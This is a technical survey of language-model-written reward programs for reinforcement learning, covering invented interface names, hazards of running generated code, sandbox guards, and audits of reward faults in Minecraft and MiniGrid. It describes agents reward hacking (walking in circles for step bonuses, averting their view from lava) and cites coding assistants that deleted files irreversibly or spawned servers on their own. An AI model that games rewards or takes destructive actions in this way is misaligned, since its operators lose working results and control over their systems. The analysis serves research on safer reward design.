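CARD gives the model the value of each reward component, so the zero was easy to see. GPT-4 responded by making the lifting reward proportional to the cube's height. This is a sensible fix if the agent never reaches the threshold, but it wouldn't help if the code used an invented field, because the new formula would multiply the same zero. The two causes can't be told apart from the component values alone. CARD's prompt suggests rescaling, rewriting or discarding any component that hardly changes during training, but discarding the lifting term would remove the only part of the reward that concerns the goal.

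A developer can distinguish between the causes by placing the cube in the air in the simulator, running the reward program once and checking whether the lifting term is still zero. The state has to come from the simulator because a person who writes a test dictionary by hand may include the entry that the real one lacks.

### Checking names without running the code

Programmers have long used static analysis, which checks code without running it. A static analysis tool checks every branch of a program, including those that a short test call never reaches.

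The number of invented names a study finds depends on what it counts as one. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, which covers 60 papers, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) define hallucinated code broadly as code that has correct syntax but does the wrong thing, doesn't run or doesn't match the request. That would include a flipped sign as well as a missing field. They list misused library functions, faulty dependencies on other software and mismatches with the environment where the code runs among the problems particular to code. They also acknowledge that hallucinations are difficult to distinguish from ordinary mistakes.

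*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation of Code Library Hallucinations* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition of hallucination, close to the hallucinated interface. It covers code that contradicts what a library offers, such as by using a library, function or parameter that doesn't exist or a value of the wrong type, but not plain syntax errors.

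Six models wrote Python programs to solve three sets of problems that require public libraries. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and three small open models (Gemma2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B). According to the paper's abstract, 8.1% to 40% of the answers used library features that don't exist, though a table later in the paper includes rates as low as 5.4%. Static analysis detected between 14% and 85% of these hallucinations, depending on the model and the problem set.

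Miranda-Pena and colleagues examined 200 hallucinations from each of the three problem sets by hand to estimate how much such tools could improve. They judged that static analysis could catch at most 77%, 70.5% and 48.5% of the hallucinations in the three sets. Two widely used checkers, Mypy and Pyright, had flagged 56.7%, 19% and 23% of the same cases, but many of those flags were for something other than the hallucination. Counting only cases flagged for the correct reason, the figures fall to 37.6%, 4% and 10%.

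Checkers miss many hallucinations because Python variables can change type while a program runs. The same operation on a data table may return one type of object for a single column and another for two columns, and a function that exists for one type may not exist for the other. Checkers also lose track of types inside nested functions. Sometimes the library's own type descriptions are too vague. One program passed a list of pairs to a NumPy function that accepts only a simple list of values, and the checkers missed the error because the type description didn't rule it out. In other cases, the error can't be detected from the code alone because the request didn't specify what kind of data the program would receive.

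Finding an invented name doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave the faulty programs to another model, o3-mini, to repair, with and without the checkers' reports. More programs ran afterwards. In one problem set, invented features made up a smaller share of the remaining errors for every model that had written the programs. In another, the share hardly changed for the three larger models, and in the third it rose for the three small ones.

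### From public libraries to simulators

These percentages don't apply directly to reward programs. The models were trained on a lot of code that uses popular public libraries, but the names in a reward interface may belong to one laboratory's simulator or exist only in the prompt. Gao and colleagues think hallucinations are more likely with private code and proprietary interfaces, because the model has had little or no training on them. Meta-World and ManiSkill2 are public benchmarks, so crash rates could be higher on a private simulator than the ones Sun and colleagues measured.

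Checking the names may be easier, however. A public library can have thousands of functions, but a reward interface often has between ten and a hundred entries, and the researcher knows all of them. Miranda-Pena and colleagues had to generate type descriptions of the libraries before the checkers were of much use. Text2Reward and CARD already describe the environment to the model as typed Python classes, and a checker could probably use much the same description to reject `after.cup_on_target` before training.

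The same checker would accept `after.get("cup_height", 0.0)`, because any text is a valid key for an ordinary dictionary. It would also accept a wrong index into an array of numbers. Giving the reward program a record with named fields, and rejecting code that supplies defaults for missing fields, would turn many of these silent errors back into execution errors.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues also tried to prevent invented names by restricting the small models to words that fit a grammar built from library documentation. In one example, a model asked to draw a horizontal plot had used a parameter that doesn't exist. Under the grammar, it used only real parameters, but the answer was still wrong. This result should carry over to reward code. A reward program written under such a grammar couldn't use `cup_height`, but it might use the height of the hand instead, and the agent would learn to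 raise an empty hand.

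## The risks of executing generated reward code

A reward program that uses only names that exist can still do damage when it runs. Careful engineers review or isolate code from a source they don't trust, but review is difficult in a reward search. Eureka automatically loads each program and starts training on it, and a person who wanted to review the code first would have to read up to 400 programs for a single task. The program then runs at every step, perhaps millions of times, and often in the same process as the simulator and the learning algorithm. A process is a running program with its own memory, so code inside the training process can access the simulator's state, the policy's weights and any file that the researcher's account can open.

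### Hazards inside the training process

An endless loop freezes training at once. A program that uses a little more time or memory at each step is harder to notice:

```python
history = []

def reward(before, after):
    history.append(distance(after.cup, after.target))
    return sum(history) / len(history) - history[-1]
```

This program stores each of the cup's distances from the target in a list and compares the current distance with the average so far. The list never gets shorter, and every call adds up the whole list. A run of a million steps therefore needs about 500 billion additions, and a run ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. If the list held 100-kilobyte camera images instead, it would take up 100 gigabytes after a million steps. A test call before training would not reveal the slowdown or the memory use.

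**Invalid numbers** can destroy the policy itself. Suppose the program rewards the share of the remaining distance that the cup has covered:

```python
    return bonus + (old - new) / old
```

If an episode starts with the cup exactly on the target and the cup stays there, the program divides zero by zero. Plain Python stops with an error. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, only prints a warning and returns NaN, which stands for "not a number". Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one such reward spoils the return of every earlier step in the episode and the average over the whole batch of steps. The learning algorithm then updates each weight w of the policy by

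w ← w − ηg

where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient computed from that batch. If g is NaN, so is the new w. Later rewards can't repair it, and the researcher has to go back to a saved copy of the policy.

Very large rewards can have the same effect. In 32-bit arithmetic, an exponential becomes infinite once its exponent passes about 88, and infinity minus infinity is NaN. In Eureka's humanoid example, the exponent of the speed term reached about 5.3. If speed had been measured in units a hundred times smaller, the exponent would have been about 530, and the exponential would have been infinite.

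**State can leak between episodes** when a program keeps its memory in the wrong place. This one should give a point the first time the hand reaches the cup:

```python
reached = False

def reward(before, after):
    global reached
    if not reached and distance(after.hand, after.cup) < 0.02:
        reached = True
        return 1.0
    return 0.0
```

The variable is outside the function, so it keeps its value when the episode ends, and the agent never receives the point again after its first success. If a thousand simulated robots train in parallel and share the program, only one of them gets the point, even if the others do the same thing. The per-episode memory that Wang and colleagues give each program avoids this, but each parallel robot would need its own memory.

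**Writing to the simulator** doesn't take a line as blatant as one that sets the cup's position to the target's. If positions are NumPy arrays, two lines that look like harmless arithmetic are enough:

```python
    offset = after.cup
    offset -= after.target
```

The first line gives the cup's position array a second name instead of copying it, so the second line changes the original array. If the simulator uses that array as its live record, the cup jumps to a new place at every step. If the array only feeds the agent's observations and the success metric, the cup stays put but both receive a false position. Writing `offset = after.cup - after.target` avoids the problem by creating a new array.

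**Files, networks and packages** are within reach of any code that runs with the researcher's permissions:

```python
import grasp_metrics

def reward(before, after):
    open("log.txt", "a").write(f"{after.cup}\n")
    return -distance(after.cup, after.target)
```

The logging line looks like a leftover from debugging. At 50 bytes a step, it writes 500 megabytes in ten million steps, and a similar line with the wrong file name and mode could overwrite a saved policy. The import normally fails if no package called `grasp_metrics` is installed. It becomes dangerous if a person or a script responds by installing whatever package has that name in a public repository.

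These examples follow from how Python and the learning algorithms work. Published cases of generated reward programs causing this kind of harm are hard to find, and most of the evidence concerns code that models wrote for other purposes.

### Evidence from other generated code

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on security exercises that required it to break a weak cipher and recover a hidden text. The model could send Python code to a server up to four times per exercise. Some of its code needed far too much memory, for example to store every six-character string in a list. The 95 printable characters form about 735 billion such strings, and the text alone would take up more than 4 terabytes. The server ran whatever code it received, and its container, an isolated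 environment for running software, crashed when the memory ran out.

The risk seems to depend on the model. Muzsai and colleagues found that hints often led smaller models to write scripts that tried every possibility and ran out of memory, while GPT-4.1 used the same hints to write more efficient code. They saw no attempts to reach outside web addresses.

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied a wider range of failures. They collected 16,586 GitHub issue reports about coding assistants, filtered them with language models and then by hand, and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary use. They sorted these into 33 types, counting some failures under several types. Fourteen failures involved resource exhaustion, 24 involved damage to the operating system or the deployment process, and 134 involved irreversible deletions. In one case of resource exhaustion,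 the assistant detected a process using the equivalent of four processor cores and responded by starting more servers in the background.

These counts show which failures can happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many sessions went well and users report only the failures they notice. The assistants also had permission to edit files and run commands as part of their work. A reward program doesn't need to do either, so deletions should be rarer, although it could still cause them if it had the same permissions.

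Only one of the 547 incidents involved an invented package, but such packages are common in generated code. *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Joseph Spracklen and colleagues examined 576,000 Python and JavaScript samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist. Al Hasan and Biswas, citing the same research, put the number of different invented names at more than 205,000. Models tend to repeat these names, so an attacker can find a common one, publish malicious code under it and wait for somebody to install it. Checking that the package exists won't catch this attack, because the attacker has already published it. A fixed list of approved packages is safer, and it is practical for reward programs because they seldom need more than a numerical library.

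None of these three studies measured reward programs.

### Direct measurements of reward programs

The closest thing to a direct measurement is a log that Wang and colleagues kept when they compared three models in 2026. Their prompt included instructions to import nothing, use only documented fields and return a finite number. All 80 programs from Claude Haiku 4.5 and all 76 from Claude Opus 5 passed the checks. DeepSeek V4 Pro needed 109 attempts to produce 80 acceptable programs:

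| Reason for rejection (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The pipeline could not extract a function from the answer | 14 |
| The program imported something | 11 |
| The program returned the wrong kind of result | 3 |
| The program used `np`, the usual short name for NumPy, without defining it | 1 |

About one DeepSeek attempt in ten broke the rule on imports, despite the instruction. The count doesn't separate dangerous imports from harmless ones, such as Python's math module. The two Claude models had no rejections in 156 attempts, but their true rate could still be as high as about 2% if the attempts are independent. At that rate, a search through 400 programs could include several that would be rejected.

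The detailed prompt and simple interface probably contributed to the clean record. Wang and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 write several candidate rewards for two simulated running and hopping robots. Because of failed checks, they got results from only 5 of 10 planned runs for one robot and 4 of 10 for the other.

The log also covers only the faults that the checks can detect. A program that slowly filled the memory or changed its inputs could pass them. The crash rates that Sun and colleagues measured cover only the mildest outcome of running generated code, in which an error ends the run without damaging anything else.

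### Guards and what they miss

Wang and colleagues run each program in a restricted namespace, where it can use only some mathematics and a short list of Python's built-in functions, such as `abs`, `min` and `len`. This blocks ordinary imports and file access. It is weaker than isolating the process, because the program still shares the training job's memory and permissions, and Python doesn't firmly separate pieces of code within one process. The restriction also doesn't prevent most of the hazards above, because a loop, a growing list, a division by zero and an assignment to the cup's position don't require any of the missing functions.

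*LARG, Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (2023) uses an early version of Wang and colleagues' dummy-input test, then prompts the language model to write a functional test for its own reward program. This second test can catch small mistakes, but if the model misunderstood the task when writing the program, the test may repeat the misunderstanding. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), which describes a system that writes rewards for the video game Minecraft, notes that some errors, such as a missing dictionary key, still appear only during actual play. States recorded from real episodes, including first and last steps, would make better test inputs. The test also needs a time limit so that an endless loop in the reward code doesn't freeze it.

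Checking that each reward is finite takes almost no compute and can be done throughout training. If the check fails, replacing the bad value with zero can encourage the agent to cause more failures. Suppose that every normal step gives a reward of −1 and that the program returns NaN whenever the cup is on the floor. Zero is then the best reward available, so the agent has an incentive to knock the cup off the table. Stopping the run or discarding the episode avoids this.

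The same problem arises when a sandbox, an isolated place to run code, fails. In *Code-A1* (2026), a system that trains language models to write programs and tests, the sandbox stops each execution after 10 seconds and retries failed ones up to five times. Samples that still get no response receive a reward of zero. The training algorithm compares each answer with others in its group, so the zeros have no effect if every answer in the group receives one. But if a sandbox fault gave one of eight correct answers a zero and the other seven got a 1, training would make that correct answer less likely.

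Running the reward program in a separate process gives it its own memory and lets the operating system stop it when it exceeds a limit. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes such a setup for testing model-written programs, which uses Firejail, a Linux sandboxing tool, with limits on memory and running time. The time limit is three times what a known correct solution needs, but at least 10 seconds and at most 30.

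Those limits suit a program that runs a few times, but a reward program runs at every step. If each call took just under 10 seconds, a million steps would take almost 116 days without exceeding the limit. A reward program therefore needs a much shorter limit per call and another for the whole run. Communication between the processes also adds about 17 minutes over ten million steps if it takes a tenth of a millisecond per step. The delay could be worse with a simulator such as Isaac Gym, because the data would have to leave the graphics processor. Sending the data for many steps at once reduces the delay.

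A separate process usually receives a copy of the state, which also protects the simulator from accidental writes. Within a single process, the pipeline has to copy both the record and the arrays it holds. Otherwise an in-place operation such as `offset -= after.target` still moves the cup. Making the arrays read-only often takes less computation, and an accidental write then raises an error instead of silently changing the state.

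A container also gives the code its own view of the file system, and the researcher can cut off its network access. But a container without limits can still run out of memory, as happened in the security exercises. Muzsai and colleagues now recommend time limits, memory limits and a list of permitted instructions. Their server also had a function for installing Python packages. With a network connection, such a function could still install a malicious package inside a container, though the damage would be easier to limit.

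All these guards protect the computer, but they don't prevent a flawed reward from producing a bad policy. The cup program that rewards the hand for reaching the target imports nothing, finishes quickly, returns finite numbers and doesn't modify the simulator. It would run without trouble in the strictest container, and the agent would still learn to move its hand to the target without the cup.

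## Minecraft rewards that run but misread the task

A person reading the cup program that rewards an empty hand might notice that it measures the wrong object. Hao Li, Xue Yang and colleagues had a language model do this kind of checking in *Auto MC-Reward*, their 2023 system for the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 reviews each reward program before training and afterwards reads logs of the agent's failed attempts.

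### Designer, critic and analyser

The system uses GPT-4 in three roles, each with its own prompt. The designer writes the reward program. Its prompt describes the task, some facts about the game and the reward interface, which includes the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, the agent's health and past positions, and an empty dictionary for storing data between steps. The program has two parts, `sparse` for reaching the goal or dying and `dense` for progress along the way. Only their signs count:

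R = sign(sparse) + 0.1 × sign(dense)

This prevents GPT-4 from choosing badly scaled rewards, although many small rewards can still add up to more than the goal.

The critic gets the program and the same background information. It is told to check whether the code follows the rules for reward functions and matches its own comments, but that it need not check the program against the task description. If the critic rejects the program, the designer revises it and the critic reviews it again, up to a total of three reviews. In the published pseudocode, a program that fails the third review is revised once more and goes into training without another check.

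After training, the analyser receives the success rate and the last 32 steps of up to ten failed attempts, but not the reward program. It then suggests causes and remedies to the designer.

### From first draft to revision

Li and colleagues print a full exchange for one task, in which the agent starts deep underground and has to get within 2 metres of a diamond without dying. With shorter names, the core of GPT-4's first draft is:

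```python
# dense
if diamond_now < diamond_before:
    reward += 1
elif diamond_now > diamond_before:
    reward -= 1
if health < memory["health"]:
    reward -= 1
memory["health"] = health

# sparse
if diamond_now < 1:
    reward += 100
if health == 0:
    reward -= 100

# total
return sign(dense) * 1 + sign(sparse) * 0.1
```

The critic flagged that `memory["health"]` doesn't exist at the first step. The designer added a check for the entry, and the critic approved the new version. The missing entry would have caused a Python error on the first call, so the review prevented one failed start.

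The critic missed two other faults. One is that the last line swaps the weights of the reward's two parts, even though the critic's prompt contained the correct line. An ordinary step towards the diamond now earns 1 point instead of 0.1, while the step that reaches the goal still earns 1.1, so reaching the goal is worth hardly more than any other step towards it.

The program also gives the goal bonus at 1 metre instead of 2. If the episode ends at 2 metres, the agent never gets the bonus, because it moves only 0.2 metres per step. Under its instructions, the critic did not have to check this. But the paper's main text gives the limit as 2 metres in one place and 1 metre in another, so the printed prompt may differ from the one GPT-4 received. A program listed elsewhere in the paper has the right weights and distance, but the printed exchange doesn't include the correction.

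Li and colleagues also found misread inputs and out-of-range list indexes only during play. For example, the list of past positions has only one entry at the first step, so a program that looks up the previous position crashes. Python's error message then goes directly to the designer.

### What only the agent's behaviour revealed

The agent trained on the approved program never succeeded in the printed test. One of the two failed attempts in the log ended in lava. The analyser recommended training the agent to avoid it, and the designer added this, again with a shorter name:

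```python
# If the agent is close to lava, give a negative reward
if "lava" in blocks_now:
    reward -= 1
```

The comment refers to nearby lava, but the condition is true whenever lava is in view, which can be up to 64 metres away. The critic approved this too, although its prompt included an instruction to compare comments with code.

Li and colleagues describe another series of revisions, in which such a penalty led the agent to look up or down so that lava left its view, and it stopped exploring properly. After the designer added a penalty for tilting the view too far, the agent learned to turn left or right and dig elsewhere. Earlier in that series, the agent had moved back and forth to collect a reward meant for exploration, until the designer rewarded unvisited places instead. In that earlier case, the code did what its comments described. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have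 had to predict how an agent might exploit the code.

An attempt at the diamond task can last 60,000 steps, but the analyser receives a log of only 32. In the printed example of a death in lava, the agent seems to be sinking from the first of these steps, and the log doesn't show how it got there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a short log hides slow failures such as walking in circles.

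The log also lists the agent as dead with a health of 0.5, which the analyser didn't mention. The interface description in the prompts, however, gives health as a whole number that is 0 at death. If the reward program receives the same reading as the log, the test `health == 0` fails and the agent never gets the penalty for dying. Nothing in the designer's or critic's prompts indicated that health could be above 0 at death.

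Printed example code for another task, approaching a cow, shows reward flooding. It gives 0.1 points for every step on which the agent moves while no cow is in view. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, wandering forever is worth about 10 points, compared with 1.1 for the step that reaches the cow. Agents trained for this task still reached the cow in more than half of their attempts, perhaps because training was short and kept them close to their initial behaviour.

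### Success rates with and without the critic

All the trained agents started from a policy that imitated about 153 hours of recorded play. The table gives their success rates on three tasks.

| Training after imitation | Diamond ore | Tree | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 2.5% | 22.4% |
| Reward for success only | 0.5% | 4.3% | 12.6% |
| Added reward for unfamiliar situations | 39.3% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
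| Added reward for repeating past successes | 39.7% | 42.5% | 23.5% |
| Added reward for images that match the task text (MineCLIP) | 40.5% | 65.6% | 44.9% |
| Auto MC-Reward | 45.2% | 73.4% | 56.3% |

Auto MC-Reward did best on all three. The table includes no reward program written by a person, so it doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with an expert. On the longer task of obtaining a diamond from scratch, Auto MC-Reward raised the success rate from 28.8% to 36.5% in forests and from 0% to 28.1% on plains.

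Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system on the diamond ore task:

| Parts in use | Success | Deaths | Escapes from lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 35.1% | 58.2% | 30.4% |
| Designer and critic | 40.5% | 49.3% | 40.7% |
| Designer and analyser | 43.1% | 47.8% | 64.8% |
| All three | 45.2% | 45.2% | 70.0% |

The agent did worse after training on unreviewed programs (35.1%) than with no further training (38.9%). The critic added 5.4 percentage points without the analyser and 2.1 with it. The analyser added 8.0 points without the critic and 4.7 with it. Their contributions overlap, presumably because the analyser's advice leads the designer to fix some faults a review would have caught. The analyser's largest effect was on escapes from lava, a danger the task description doesn't mention.

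The paper gives no error bars for these figures. Distinguishing 43.1% from 45.2% with reasonable confidence would require about 4,500 test attempts per version, even before accounting for random variation between training runs and between generated programs. The critic's added benefit over the analyser alone is therefore uncertain.

These results are for GPT-4 in 2023. When Li and colleagues tried other models on the lava case, the smaller Mistral Medium did better than GPT-4. Newer models may well be better reviewers, but we can't tell from this experiment how much better.

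### A reviewer with the same blind spots

The main reason to use a language model as a critic is that a review takes one call to the model, while each training run takes 256,000 frames of play. The critic can also compare the code with its stated purpose. Li and colleagues describe a program that penalises "magma" when the block's name in the game is "lava". The program runs without error, but the penalty never applies. A critic with the block names in its prompt can spot the mismatch, although checking the code against a list of valid names would also find it.

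But the designer and the critic are the same model with nearly the same information, so they can share a misreading, as LEARN-Opt's analysers can. Suppose that 10% of programs contain a slip and another 10% a misunderstanding of the game, and that the critic catches 80% of the slips but only 10% of the misunderstandings. Review then cuts the share of faulty programs from 20% to 11%, and about four in five of the remaining faults are misunderstandings. A program that has passed review may look safer than it is, because the remaining faults are mostly of the kind the critic is bad at finding.

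Using a different model as critic would help with errors peculiar to GPT-4, but not with the health reading, where the description itself appears to be wrong. The critic missed the swapped weights even though its prompt contained the right answer, but one printed exchange can't show how often that happens.

### Learning the weights from results

Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reward*, reduce what the language model has to get right. Their system, LaRe, is for tasks in which the agent receives a single reward, R(τ), at the end of an episode τ. GPT-4o writes a function φ that returns several measures of how well things are going at each step, such as a robot's height, stability and effort. A small neural network, f, learns how to turn these measures into step rewards that add up to the final one, by minimising

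E[ (R(τ) − Σ f(φ(sₜ, aₜ)))² ]

If GPT-4o returns a measure with the wrong sign, f can learn to reverse it, but in the Minecraft program only another revision would correct the sign.

In the checking procedure that Qu and colleagues call self-verification, GPT-4o writes five candidate functions and then a sixth that combines them. The system runs this function on randomly collected states and returns any error message to GPT-4o until the code works. Without this error checking, between 0% and 40% of the functions ran, depending on the task. All of them ran with it, necessarily, since the system retries until the code works. Leaving out the combined function lowered the agents' returns on the two robot tasks where Qu and colleagues tested this.

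Neither step checks the meaning of the code. Qu and colleagues print a sample function in which GPT-4o tries to measure whether a humanoid robot is upright. The function ran, so it would have passed, but it gives the same score to an upright robot and an upside-down one. Four numbers describe the orientation of the torso, and a comment in the code gives the ideal as 0, 0, 0 and 1. The code subtracts the sum of their absolute values from 1, which gives 0 both for the ideal and for 1, 0, 0 and 0, the values for a robot that is upside down.

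LaRe can tolerate this fault because f can rely on another measure, the height of the torso. But LaRe can't recover information that φ omits, and it also needs a reliable final reward. In most experiments this was the sum of the benchmark's own step rewards, which contains much more information than a record of success or failure. However, LaRe also beat the alternatives in one test with a yes-or-no signal.

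In a direct comparison, LaRe did better than reward functions that the language model wrote in full. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's functions relating the measures to each other incorrectly. To rule out that GPT-4o already knew the tasks from its training data, they also invented one in which three agents spread out to form the largest possible triangle while avoiding obstacles. On this task, agents trained with LaRe performed about as well as agents trained on the true step rewards.

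### Disagreement as a warning sign

Another approach is to ask the model for the same piece of code several times and see whether the answers agree. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, does this for each term of a reward function, such as speed or stability. The uncertainty of a term Rᵢ is

U(Rᵢ) = 1 − max(S_text, S_semantic)

S_text measures how similar the versions are as strings of characters. S_semantic compares them using CodeBERT, a model that maps code to points in a space where similar code should lie close together. When U is high, the language model writes alternatives and the system keeps the most consistent one. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to choose the next settings to test, then tunes the numbers in each term separately.

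U measures disagreement, which is only loosely related to error. If every version penalises "magma", U is 0. U can also be low when two versions have opposite effects. The lines `reward -= 1` and `reward += 1` differ in one character out of 11, so if S_text is the share of matching characters, U is at most 0.09. U is better suited to finding terms that the task description leaves open, where the model writes something different each time.

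Mo reports that the uncertainty step cut the training iterations needed to reach the same performance by 20%. Tuning the terms separately instead of together raised the average score on nine Isaac Gym tasks by 12.4%. These results appear only as averages in the text, without error bars or the name of the language model.

The full system scored 5.62 on those tasks and Eureka scored 2.66, on a scale where the human-written reward scores 1. Without the 12.4% gain from separate tuning, the full system would still have scored about 5.0. The reported benefit of the uncertainty step is faster training. Most of the lead over Eureka must therefore come from something these ablations don't isolate.

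## An audit of failed rewards in grid-world puzzles

Auto MC-Reward and LaRe both include checks for faulty reward code, but their results don't show which faults are common. Wang and colleagues read 49 programs that had needed revision and labelled each one with its main fault. They also tested how well their repair loop, which sends the model a diagnosis after each probe run, corrects such faults. The main experiments used an October 2025 version of Claude Haiku 4.5.

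### Tasks and training

Nine of the 13 tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid. One of them is DoorKey-8×8, the puzzle with the key, the locked door and the goal. KeyCorridor also has a key and a locked door, but an attempt succeeds when the agent picks up the right object, according to the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*, the puzzle's official description. The other four tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A robot arm has to reach a point in two of them, and a simulated body has to run or hop forwards in the other two.

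The agent sees a 7-by-7 window of squares. The reward program also receives the agent's position and other facts, including short text messages about events such as opening a door. Wang and colleagues prepared these fields for the reward program, and they acknowledge that the method needs some information of this kind. Their results don't cover tasks where a reward program would have to interpret camera images.

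Each agent trains with PPO for 3,000 episodes on the puzzles, and its success rate is the share of the last 100 episodes in which it succeeded. Most results are averages over ten seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. In this study each seed also has its own reward program, so results can differ between seeds because of luck in training or because of the reward code.

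### The faults in 49 programs

Wang and colleagues labelled 23 of the 49 programs as reward flooding and 17 as a misunderstanding of the environment or its interface. One program had bonuses too small to guide the agent, and the other eight had mixed faults or no clear one. Flooding was the most common fault in the MuJoCo programs, and misunderstanding in the MiniGrid programs.

All 49 programs came from the logs of the repair procedure, which on the puzzles revises a program only if the agent succeeds less than 95% of the time in a short trial. The counts therefore cover only programs that had already missed that threshold and don't show how often Haiku 4.5 writes a faulty reward.

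The labels are also the authors' own. To see whether another reader would assign the same ones, Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label the 49 programs independently. Its labels matched theirs on 35. It identified 15 of the 23 flooding programs (65% recall), with one false alarm (94% precision), and put the other eight among the rare or mixed cases. It identified all 17 misunderstandings, again with one false alarm. Misreadings of the environment seem fairly easy to recognise in the code, while flooding is harder to tell apart from merely clumsy shaping.

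### Why the agent walked in circles

One program for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The trained agent walked in circles collecting these points and completed the puzzle in about 5% of attempts.

The return explains why. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* gives the puzzle's own reward as 0 for failure and, for success,

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

*Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives a limit of 640 steps for the 8×8 grid. That is ten steps per square, the same ratio as the 360-step limit that *StructRL* (2026) gives for the 6×6 grid. If Wang and colleagues kept the standard limit, an agent that reaches the goal on its 30th step receives a reward of 0.958.

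They trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so at the start of the episode that reward is worth 0.99²⁹ × 0.958, or about 0.72. Suppose that all 30 steps were forward steps. The bonuses are then worth another 0.52:

0.72 + 0.02 × (1 − 0.99³⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.72 + 0.52 = 1.24

An agent that keeps walking forward and never reaches the goal earns

0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.00

The step limit hardly changes this, because a point earned 640 steps from now has a discounted value of less than 0.002. An agent that actually walks must also turn, which earns nothing, but each lap around the edge of a 3×3 block of squares takes eight forward steps and four turns, so walking in this loop is still worth about 1.3. If the program checks only whether the agent chose the forward action, the agent can face a wall and collect the full 2.00 without moving.

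The step bonus would have to be much smaller to be safe. Under the same assumptions, the agent earns more by walking forever than by finishing if the bonus exceeds about 0.0097 per step, roughly a hundredth of the reward for the goal. A single bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key is about 20 times that threshold but does far less harm, because the agent can't earn more of it by delaying the goal. The prompt had included a request for one-time bonuses.

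### Misread actions and invented fields

The second common fault covers both invented fields and misread action numbers. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent to the left, action 1 turns it to the right, and only action 2 moves it. The prompt lists these as "left", "right" and "forward", so a model could easily take the first two for directions of movement. Suppose that the door is on the right and the model writes:

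```python
    if action == 1:        # move right, towards the door
        shaped += 0.02
```

This program rewards the agent for spinning on the spot. It raises no error because action 1 exists, and the printed reward values would not show that the agent was turning instead of walking.

Looking up an invented field would probably not cause an error either, because the two Haiku programs that Wang and colleagues print look up every field with a default value.

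### Diagnosis and repair

If the agent succeeds in at least 95% of attempts in the 500-episode probe run, the program goes into full training. Otherwise a script produces the diagnosis by applying three tests to the numbers from the run:

| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Average reward above 0.5 and success below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Average reward below 0.1 and success below 10% |
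| Learning plateau | Success between 10% and 70%, gain of less than 5 points, and more than 1,000 episodes |

The prompt for the next version includes any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, such as giving a bonus at every step or confusing turning with moving. If the third probe run still falls short, Haiku rewrites the program once more, and that version goes into full training without a probe run.

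The circling agent would set off the first warning, since 0.02 points per step can add up to 12.8 over an episode. The third warning never appears because the probe runs are too short. None of the tests examines the code itself, so none checks for a misread action number. Only the fixed list mentions that mistake, even though a third of the audited programs involved misunderstandings.

In Wang and colleagues' example, the first program gave a reward of 0.2 for the key, 0.25 for the door and 0.01 for every step the agent held the key with the door shut. They call the last term reward flooding. It does less damage than the bonus for walking. Suppose the agent picks up the key on step 10, opens the door on step 20 and reaches the goal on step 30. From the moment it has the key, finishing is worth about 1.1, and holding the key until time runs out is worth about 1.0. Finishing is better by only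 about 0.1, compared with about 1.0 without the step bonus, so an agent that doesn't yet know where the goal is has little reason to look for it.

This agent succeeded in 29% of attempts in the first probe run, and the next two versions reached 67% and 78%. The final version reached 99%, but after 3,000 episodes instead of 500, so some of the last improvement may simply come from longer training. The code also differs from its description. Wang and colleagues list position tracking among the improvements that guide the agent through the grid. With shorter names, the lines for the first room are:

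```python
    if x > memory["furthest_x"]:
        memory["furthest_x"] = x
```

The program records how far to the right the agent has been but never uses the record to calculate a reward. The same is true of the lines for the second room. An earlier version gave a bonus for progress to the right, but a later rewrite seems to have dropped it. The remaining repair consists mostly of a penalty for standing still for more than 60 steps and the removal of the step bonus.

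### Success rates before and after repair

The table compares agents trained on the puzzle's own reward, Haiku's unrevised first program (one-shot), a repaired program, and a program written by a person.

| Puzzle | No shaping | One-shot | Repaired | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
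| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Repair made the largest difference on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, where the agent must complete several steps in order and the reward program can detect each one. Both gains over one-shot programs remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The KeyCorridor average covers ten agents whose results varied widely. At least half reached 100%, but one reached only 19% and another 50%.

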